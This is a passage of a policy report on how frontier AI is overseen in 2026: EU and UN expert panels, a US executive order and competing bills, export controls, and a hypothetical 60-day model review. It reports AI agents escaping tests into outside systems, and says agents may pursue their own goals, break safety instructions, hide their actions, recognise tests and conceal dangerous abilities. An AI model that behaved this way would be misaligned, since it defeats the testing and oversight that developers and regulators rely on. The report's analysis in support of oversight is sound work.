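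The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's escapes, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a Claude model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the British institute, the Commission can fine a developer for incomplete answers.

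On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission, and perhaps eventually the Court of Justice, will have to decide how far the exemption goes. The panel could help determine whether a competent risk assessment would have predicted that these agents could escape, which is a factual question that the lawyers cannot answer.

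### A separate forum for interested parties

The Commission also has an Advisory Forum, whose 174 members come from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe. They are there partly because they have a stake in the rules. On 16 November 2026 they elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members discussed AI agents and AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company.

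The forum cannot issue qualified alerts, but it can tell the Commission things a panel of scientists may not know, such as what a small company would lose if a model were no longer sold. Keeping the forum separate from the panel lets businesses argue for their interests without voting on how dangerous a model is.

### Panels without a decision to inform

The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region of the world and assess evidence for governments. The panel released its first thematic brief, about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026.

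The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The first lesson from the incident was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of human control, but warned that people might not be able to stop a more capable system even though this incident was stopped.

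The UN panel published a brief interpreting the incident weeks before the EU panel helped write questions about it. But no agency has to respond to the brief, and OpenAI doesn't have to give the UN panel any documents. A government might tighten its rules in response, or ignore the brief.

The International AI Safety Report is even further from individual decisions. Governments commissioned it at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. They summarise published research and point out where experts disagree, but they do not recommend policies. Governments that want very different laws can therefore accept the report, and officials without scientific training can use it as a common starting point. However, it cannot keep up with AI releases,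 and Anthropic launched Fable 5 four months after the second edition.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. This overlap helps the three groups avoid repeating one another's work, but it makes agreement between them weaker evidence.

### Officials and science advisers in the United States

In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Because they are serving officials, the task force is not an independent advisory commission. At least one of the agencies they run, the Federal Trade Commission, can sue companies.

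The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael, the Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

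This arrangement could be fast because the people who receive the report already run parts of the government. But they cannot rely on a single report on three broad subjects to decide what to do about a model that a developer finishes next spring. The officials could ask the science advisers again, but the published plans do not require them to.

| Body | Members | What it produces | Link to a decision on a model |
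|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Opinions, questions and alerts | The AI Office must act on an alert or close it |
| EU Advisory Forum | 174 people from industry, civil society and universities | Advice on the Act and its effects | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Assessments for governments | None |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 contributors | A summary of published research | None |
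| US President's science advisers | Advisers to the President | A report on three areas of risk | Indirect, through the task force |

### Choices in designing a panel

A government can keep a standing panel or assemble a new group for each problem. A standing panel can start work as soon as a worrying test result arrives, because officials have already checked its members for conflicts of interest and the members have agreed to confidentiality. The EU took more than eight months to appoint its experts after applications closed, which is too long to wait during a dispute over a release. A new group can include the right specialists for the problem, but whoever picks them may already know which side each one favours. The EU keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants it did not appoint, mainly to replace members who leave. A government could also use such a list to add specialists to a standing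 panel for a single case.

A panel that may speak only when asked is easy to silence, as the drop in FDA committee meetings in 2025 showed. The EU panel can work on its own initiative, which protects it from this. But the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so experts who prepare an alert apparently do so unpaid. A small budget controlled by the chair would cover that work.

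Members working on their own initiative may also have trouble getting confidential test results. Only a rapporteur appointed for a task can ask for a developer's documents, and the regulation has no rule on whether members preparing an alert will have one. Without one, they may have to rely on leaks, published reports and their own experiments, even though an alert is most valuable when the public evidence is incomplete. A legislature could let any group preparing an alert appoint its own rapporteur, while keeping the rules on secrecy.

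Panels also have to decide how to report disagreement. If they look for wording that everyone can accept, they may remove the sentence that matters most. A vote is clearer, but it doesn't show how sure the members are. The EU panel's rules can allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. This saves time on routine matters, but experts may stay silent because they are busy rather than because they agree.

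The invented test from earlier shows why an agency should know when a panel is split. That test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the agency delays a model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%. Suppose that before the test, half of a panel puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 2%, and the other half puts it at 30%. The model then passes the test.

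| Estimate before the test | Chance of danger after a pass | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | Release |
| 16% (the average) | 4.1% | Release |
| 30% | 8.7% | Delay |

An agency that trusts both groups equally could use the average and release the model. But if it sees the split, it also knows that settling the experts' dispute could change the decision. They might disagree, for example, about whether criminals could run the model without the developer noticing, and a few days of testing might answer that question. If all the members had said 16%, the agency would have had no such dispute to investigate.

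Panels should publish the range of their members' estimates and let members write signed dissents. Some members may find it harder to change their minds once they have taken a public position, and a developer could quote a weak dissent to delay action. Panels can limit both problems by collecting a first round of estimates in private and asking dissenters to identify the assumption they reject.

The agency's reply matters as much as the advice. EU law already requires the Commission to give reasons when it departs from its medicines committee's advice, and could require the same for the expert panel's alerts. For each alert it closes, the AI Office could publish a page stating which facts it disputed, which risks it accepted and what new evidence would reopen the case, with any secrets in a confidential annex. Publishing an unchecked alert could hurt an innocent company, so the office could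 wait until it has decided. A deadline of, say, a month would prevent it from using an unfinished inquiry as a reason to stay silent.

### Experts with ties to developers

The usual objection to an independent AI panel is that there aren't enough independent experts. Many of the people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them. Others have tested models for developers, or depend on developers for access, research money or their next job. A strict rule against such ties could leave a panel of people who know the subject only from published papers, while a loose rule could let companies influence the advice on their own products.

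The EU filled all 60 seats on its expert panel while excluding developers' employees and contractors whose ties could affect their judgment. Some members still have past or indirect connections to developers. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, an evaluator that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such experience is a good reason to want them on the panel. But the rule is unclear about indirect ties, because it covers an expert's own contracts with a developer and does not mention contracts held by the expert's employer. The employer's contracts should appear in the public declarations, and the Commission has to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns experts to a task.

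With 60 members, the Commission can usually find three who have no connection to the developer. Keeping conflicted members out of a vote of the whole panel is harder. Members with a tie to the developer could answer questions about the model and then abstain, and the panel could require a majority of the remaining members. Developers' own engineers could also explain their systems at a hearing without voting.

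The EU rule applies only during a member's term, so someone could leave a developer just before joining the panel and return just after leaving it. A waiting period of a year before and after the term would make this less tempting, but it would also exclude some people with recent knowledge, and a government might have to pay members more to make up for the jobs they could not take.

Strong opinions can bias an expert, as financial ties can. Someone who has spent years arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't, may find it as hard to accept contrary evidence as someone with a consulting contract. A panel that excluded everyone with a strong opinion about AI wouldn't have enough experts, but it can include people who disagree and have them write down what they expect a test to show before they see the result.

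## Who sets the standard and who decides in United States law and bills

No U.S. federal statute limits how dangerous a frontier model may be or names an agency to decide whether a developer can release one. The president and his officials rely on a voluntary scheme and on powers that Congress gave them for other purposes. In 2026, members of both parties and the head of one large developer proposed replacements for this arrangement. They disagree about who should decide and whether that body should act before a release, after it, or only in an emergency.

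### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It required the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber-defence agency, CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and gave them 60 days to do so. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testing centre.

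The officials also had to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the threshold, so a developer could learn that its model is covered without knowing what the threshold is. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

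Developers choose whether to take part. They can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help select those partners. The order sets no penalty for declining and gives no official the power to delay a launch after a bad result. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

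Trump's order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use that section as their authority for a licensing system, but a later clause expressly preserves the powers that other laws give them. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the designation.

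The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order leaves some doubt about whether the director decides, since developers are to ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies. But if one office does both, nobody outside it can catch a mistake. For example, a benchmark that gives models too small a computing budget, a problem the British institute ran into with Mythos Preview, would let a dangerous model score below the threshold.

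As a remedy, the Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit or university-run organisations that do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies authorise them. Cloud companies usually hire the FedRAMP assessors, so the proposed assessors would be more independent of industry.

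Assessment by the research centres that the Federation names would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors those centres and the NSA is part of the department. A centre that found a serious flaw in the NSA's benchmark would be criticising its own sponsor. Letting another department choose some of the assessors would reduce the problem, as would giving assessors the right to report disagreements to Congress in classified form.

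The Federation also wants NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body, to publish criteria for "trusted partners". Early access to a model that finds software flaws lets a bank or hospital repair its systems before attackers get a similar tool. At present, an organisation that the government leaves out can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or wasn't well connected.

### Export controls and the June withdrawal

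Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic by sending it an "is-informed letter". Such a letter tells one exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product, and the department can send one without first publishing a general rule. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

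American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An export rule could therefore apply to users in California, so Anthropic, which couldn't check its users' nationality, withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone. The law lets the government act quickly and severely, with few of the protections that usually come with a licensing system. Congress exempted most decisions under the law from the ordinary requirements for public notice and court review. In June the same department judged the evidence, issued the order, enforced it and decided when to lift it.

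Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, titled its October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The withdrawal is one reason for describing the system as de facto licensing. Another is that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Neither company needed a licence under the executive order. But a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's model off the market has a strong reason to get officials' agreement before launching its own. If developers wait for that agreement, officials have little need for a formal veto.

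This informal system restricts developers much as licensing would, but without published criteria, a deadline or an appeal. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The withdrawal could also weaken the voluntary scheme, because a developer that volunteers a model for testing may give officials the evidence they need to suspend it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance.

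### Proposals for a new system

The bills and plans differ most in what they would make compulsory.

| Plan | Standards and advice | Testing | Decision and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Government, if the developer agrees | Developer decides; no penalties |
| Senator Warner's July bill | An AI Risk Board based at NIST | NSA, which must receive the model before release | Fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply |
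| FRONTIER Act, July text | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Private verifiers that the Under Secretary licenses | Under Secretary makes the rules and oversees the verifiers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Energy Department | No deployment without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | NIST, with other federal agencies | Government and independent testers | No release before a successful independent audit; penalties undecided |
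| Dario Amodei's plan | A qualified government agency | Government, or testers it licenses | Government could block a release or a training run |

Lawmakers first have to say which models a law covers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which two senators from opposite parties introduced in September 2025, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A developer can work out how many operations a model will need before training starts, but the count is only a rough guide to danger because better methods can produce a more capable model with less computing.

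Warner's bill uses capability instead. It covers models that perform well, or "could be modified to" perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but the government may have to test a model to find out whether it had the right to demand the test. A law could use computing power to determine which models a developer must submit, and test results to determine what further duties apply.

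The framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would cover far more dangers than the executive order does. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST's standards would address cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents escaping from tests. But the framework is a set of principles without legislative text. An aide told Roll Call that later negotiations would set the penalties, which could be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

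The same aide suggested dividing the tests by subject. People with national security expertise would test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private testers might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test. This division is sensible because many of the people who study deceptive models work outside government. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the whole programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already have experts on nuclear weapons but would have to recruit for some of the other subjects. It would also require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

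The FRONTIER Act would rely more on private organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. It went from a 269-page discussion draft to a bill in Congress within seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong analysis. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on subjects including the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and the licensing of verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Under revisions proposed since then, the government would assign the evaluators.

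The Under Secretary would also receive reports of "critical safety incidents". These include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but deception counts only outside "a designed evaluation". The worst incidents of summer 2026 began inside evaluations and then affected real systems. An agent that broke out of a test would probably count under loss of control. If it also lied to the people running the test, lawyers could argue about whether the deception had to be reported. The bill should state that, for this purpose, an evaluation ends once a model acts on anything outside the test.

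The minimum daily fines in both bills would be small for a large developer. A developer with sales of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day. Warner's minimum fine would cost it less than 0.1% of that, and the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum about 0.9%. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes Warner's fine as applying for as long as the model remains available. Both bills set only minimums, so a court or agency could ask for more, but a company in a close race might treat the minimum as a business expense. A power to order the model off the market would be a stronger threat.

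Warner's Risk Board may be the nearest thing in these plans to an advisory commission, though it would be based at NIST, which also houses the government's testing centre. Executive Order 14409 has no independent advisers, since everyone the NSA's director must consult is a serving official. If the director consults only people who work for the president, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision followed the evidence or the administration's policy.

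### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now proposes much broader legislation than he did about a year ago. In 2025 he asked Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models and publish plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside developers, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for the overall pace of development. He still thinks a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable".

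Under the proposal described in Parekh (2026), *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, a technology industry newsletter, developers would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. Government testers, or private testers licensed by the government, would examine the model for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could then block a release or stop a training run. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

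Amodei considered controlling the pace of development by limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers to let an agency block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. This gives developers a reason to invest in safety, because a developer that makes its model safer can go ahead, whereas it would gain nothing from better safeguards under a limit on computing. The agency needs good tests for this to work, because a model that can hide a dangerous ability will appear to fall below the threshold.

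Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train", because the agency could stop a model even without an imminent danger. That power would exceed the FDA's power over laboratory research but resemble its power to block a first trial in people. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published their own essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, which companies would raise as they proved their safeguards. They named no government role or means of enforcement.

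### A veto, an order to correct or an emergency stop

A veto before release prevents a developer from offering a model until somebody approves it. Corrective powers let the developer launch first and the agency order changes if it finds a violation, much as American car makers sell new cars without prior approval but may have to recall them. An emergency power lets officials stop a model quickly when it appears to threaten serious harm. A country can have all of these powers, but each requires different evidence, and mistakes in using each harm different people.

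A veto puts the burden on the developer to show that its model meets the standard. The agency can be cautious because it can act before anybody depends on the model. Under the earlier rule, an agency delays a release when the chance of danger exceeds the loss from delay divided by the harm, and one agency in the example had a threshold of 5%. If withdrawing the model after launch causes three times the loss that delay would, because users have built it into their work, the threshold rises to 15%. If half of the harm has also already happened or can no longer be prevented, the threshold doubles to 30%. An agency that would reasonably hold back a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous might therefore also reasonably leave it on sale once people were using it.

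A veto also holds up safe models while the agency works through its queue. A deadline can limit the delay, but the law then has to specify what happens if the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's policy blueprint on this point. The blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator ran out of time. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the evaluator's capacity.

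The earlier example shows how much depends on this choice. Of its 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of those. Suppose the agency blocks every model the test flags but can finish only 60% of its reviews on time.

| What happens if the agency misses the deadline | Dangerous models released at the deadline | Safe models still waiting for a review |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | 52 | 0 |
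| The model has to wait | 12 | 360 |

With full staffing, the agency would miss only 20 dangerous models and leave no safe ones waiting. An underfunded agency therefore either lets dangerous models through or holds up safe ones, and Congress decides which when it writes the default. Congress could allow a short extension when the testers have found something worrying and can say what they still need to check, with automatic release for all other models. This would limit delays to the models most likely to be dangerous, but developers would need a way to challenge repeated extensions.

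Under Cantwell's framework, a developer couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the federal standards. This leaves some doubt about who can block a release. If the audit alone decides, a private auditor in effect acts as both the testing laboratory and the deciding agency. It would be safer to treat the audit as evidence and have a public official sign the decision.

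Corrective powers suit dangers that appear gradually or that nobody thought to test for. They let a regulator learn from real use, and most developers never have to wait for permission. But they offer little protection against models that anyone can download, and an order to improve safeguards doesn't undo an attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of an emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Homeland Security Department could order them to use that ability, in consultation with the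 commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

Almost any system of oversight needs an emergency power like this, because tests miss some problems. The requirement to maintain a working shutdown is useful even if the government never orders one. But an emergency power is a poor substitute for earlier review. Officials would have to decide within hours using whatever evidence they had, as they did over Fable 5, and would be tempted to use the power for problems that weren't emergencies. A legislature could make each order expire after, say, 14 days unless the agency published its reasons and an independent body agreed that the danger continued. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so under this rule the Commerce Department would have had to publish its reasons by day 14 to keep them in force.

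A veto on release would not have stopped agents from breaking into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Amodei's plan covers internal use and training, and Cantwell wants standards for development as well as deployment. For these earlier stages, an agency could set conditions in advance, such as no live internet access during dangerous tests, and inspect developers to check that they comply. Requiring approval for every internal experiment would overwhelm any agency that Congress is likely to fund.

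### The case against a powerful regulator

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Capture usually means a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In the newspaper column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that large companies don't need to capture rules they originated themselves.

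This worry has a sound economic basis. If testing and paperwork cost every frontier developer $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in sales would spend 0.05% of its sales on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. The larger company might welcome such a rule even if it made nobody safer. Licensed testers could also be scarce, and the companies that already employ them might get the earliest appointments.

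Amodei's plan includes several terms that a company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to request. The government could stop Anthropic's own training runs, evaluators would work inside its offices, and complying with the rules wouldn't protect it from lawsuits. These terms are reasons to doubt that regulatory capture explains the whole plan, but they don't justify letting Anthropic write the details. Some of the companies' strongest critics agree with Sacks on this point. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations insisted that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. A levy based on sales and an exemption for models well below the frontier would reduce the burden on small firms.

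Sacks also argues that companies that want to slow down don't need permission from Washington (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic has partly proved him right. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes. The difference suggests how much less a company will do alone when its competitors can keep going. A law would remove the disadvantage of waiting among companies in the United States, but not against developers abroad.

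Trump objected for nearly the opposite reason. In a post quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The same rules are unlikely to both entrench these companies and ruin them, although different rules could do either. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, made the more familiar argument that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Slowing innovation does real harm, including to patients and businesses who would have benefited from a model sooner. A law could reduce that harm by setting short deadlines and defining covered models narrowly.

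Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. A board that writes a standard, decides whether a company has met it and sets the penalty concentrates power in the way that the Federation of American Scientists criticises in the NSA's role. Separate judges could limit such a board's power and give developers somewhere to contest its decisions. But "judges" might mean private evaluators, a panel of experts or officials who hear appeals. If they are private evaluators, somebody would still have to write the standard and choose them, and without a public body, developers could easily end up doing both.

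Cruz also wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "patchwork" of state laws, according to Roll Call. A developer with one model and fifty sets of rules would waste effort on duplicate tests. But if Congress overrode state laws and the federal agency did nothing, no other government in the country could act. Amodei and the organisations that wrote to the Senate want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. As a compromise, states could accept the results of a federal test but keep their own power to act on them, so that developers would run each test once.

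### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September, but Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

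Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee and turn her principles into a bill. She would still need Republican votes, because most legislation requires 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill. A bill that requires existing agencies to test and to explain their decisions therefore seems more likely to pass than one that creates a new regulator with a veto. Cantwell has co-sponsored a Republican's bill to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis and have it develop voluntary standards.

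The new majority can investigate without Trump's signature. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies in 2027 and warns companies to make sure that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress. Committees could also ask the Commerce Department what evidence it had against Fable 5 and ask the NSA, in a closed session, how it chose its threshold for covered models.

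## A worked timetable for reviewing one model

Splitting a review between three bodies adds handover time to the testing time. Whether the bodies can keep up depends on how long each step takes and how often new models arrive.

### Review periods and release rates

The periods in American AI policy look comparable, but they measure different things.

| Process | Length | What happens in that time |
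|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Officials examine a model before other trusted partners get it, if the developer volunteers |
| Senator Warner's bill | At least 21 days | The NSA has access before the model goes on the market |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | The developer waits before using a new model to help build the next one |
| FDA, new type of drug | 6 or 10 months, after a 60-day check of the application | Staff review trials that the company has already finished |
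| European Medicines Agency | Up to 210 days, plus pauses while the company answers questions | Experts assess finished trials, before the European Commission decides |
| NRC, new reactor | No more than 18 months, under the president's 2025 order | Staff and advisers review the design and site |

The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give officials only a week and still take part. Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), sets a minimum instead and would require the developer to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would then send guidance that the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety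 bill after Republican objection* (2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked the bill.

Drug and reactor reviews are a poor guide to how long an AI review should last. The FDA's ten-month drug review begins after years of trials, whereas a testing laboratory has to do much of its testing of an AI model during the review. Delay also uses up more of an AI model's useful life. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 60-day review takes a third of that time, while an 18-month review takes 2.5% of the life of a reactor that runs for 60 years.

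The release rate is the larger problem. Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. That is about one model every 12 days. The average number of models under review equals the release rate multiplied by the length of the review. At that pace, Google DeepMind alone would have two or three models in a 30-day review at any time, five in a 60-day review and about 25 in a ten-month review.

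Shorter reviews leave little time for testing. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations. That is longer than the minimum in Warner's bill, and it would leave two of the order's 30 days for everything else. In practice, testers have often had less time. Outside evaluators, for example, spent about a week on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If all five released models at Google's pace and each model were tested for 28 days, a laboratory would be testing about 11 models at once. Stein and colleagues allowed up to a dozen auditors for each threat, so testing all those models for six threats could take about 820 people. If only one release in four needed the full review, about 200 would be enough. No government's AI testing body is known to have 820 testers,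 so a workable system has to decide quickly which releases need a full review.

### Sixty days, step by step

The following timetable is hypothetical. A developer has finished a model that is better at hacking than its predecessor and wants to sell it to everyone. The developer needs the agency's permission to release it, so it submits the model for review on day 1.

| Days | Step | What the responsible body passes on | Who may see it |
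|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Submission | A fixed copy of the model, its safeguards, the release plan and the developer's own test records | Agency and laboratory |
| 4–31 | Laboratory tests | A draft report with scores, methods and the tests' estimated error rates | Laboratory, then developer |
| 32–36 | Factual correction | The corrected report and a list of changes | Developer, commission and agency |
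| 37–48 | Advisory opinion | A recommendation, the range of members' estimates and any dissents | Agency and developer, later the public |
| 49–60 | Decision | Permission or refusal, reasons and conditions | Public, except for dangerous details and trade secrets |
| After 60 | Monitoring | Incident reports, changes to the model and repeat test results | Agency and laboratory, with public summaries |

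The developer must not alter the submitted copy during the review. It also provides a version without the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The agency lists the possible decisions: a general release, a release to vetted customers, or a delay. It can keep the submission secret for now, because news of an unreleased model would help competitors and could move share prices.

The laboratory spends one week running automated tests for every major danger, then three weeks investigating whatever looks worrying. In this example, the model takes over a simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts, and attackers need 11 hours to get past its safeguards. If the model tries to leave the test environment, the laboratory tells the developer and the agency the same day rather than waiting for the report.

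The developer then has five days to check the draft. The developer notices that the laboratory ran some attacks against an out-of-date classifier. The laboratory repeats them, and the attackers now need 19 hours. The final report gives both figures and explains the difference, so the commission can see how the developer's complaint changed the result.

Five commission members with no ties to the developer read the full report, including the working attacks. The other members read a version that omits the attacks. The commission questions the developer and the laboratory at a hearing, then recommends selling the model only to vetted customers until the safeguards improve. Its opinion states how likely the members think a serious attack is under each type of release.

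The agency has 12 days to weigh that risk against what other customers would lose. It shows the developer its draft conditions, in case one is impossible to meet. On day 60 it permits sales to vetted customers and promises to reconsider a general release once attackers need at least 40 hours to break the safeguards. It publishes its reasons, the commission's opinion and the test results. It puts the attack methods in a confidential annex for the developer and the officials who need them.

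The developer must then report successful attacks and important changes, and the laboratory repeats a few tests each month. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University has urged lawmakers to combine tests before release with reports of harm afterwards, since early tests are "not enough". The agency in this example would also need reports from customers and victims, because a developer may never hear about a successful attack.

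For 28 of the 60 days, only the laboratory works on the model. The submission check, corrections, opinion and decision take the other 32 days, so they would not fit into a 30-day review even without testing. A government that wants a 30-day review has to combine some of the bodies or have them work in parallel.

### A weak test, a split commission and an overruled one

The review will be less useful if the laboratory sees no dangerous behaviour but suspects that the model recognised many of the tests. The laboratory might then report a pass with a catch rate of between 40% and 80%. That range was too wide to settle the decision in the earlier probability example, because the chance of danger falls below the example's 5% threshold only if the true rate is above about 57%.

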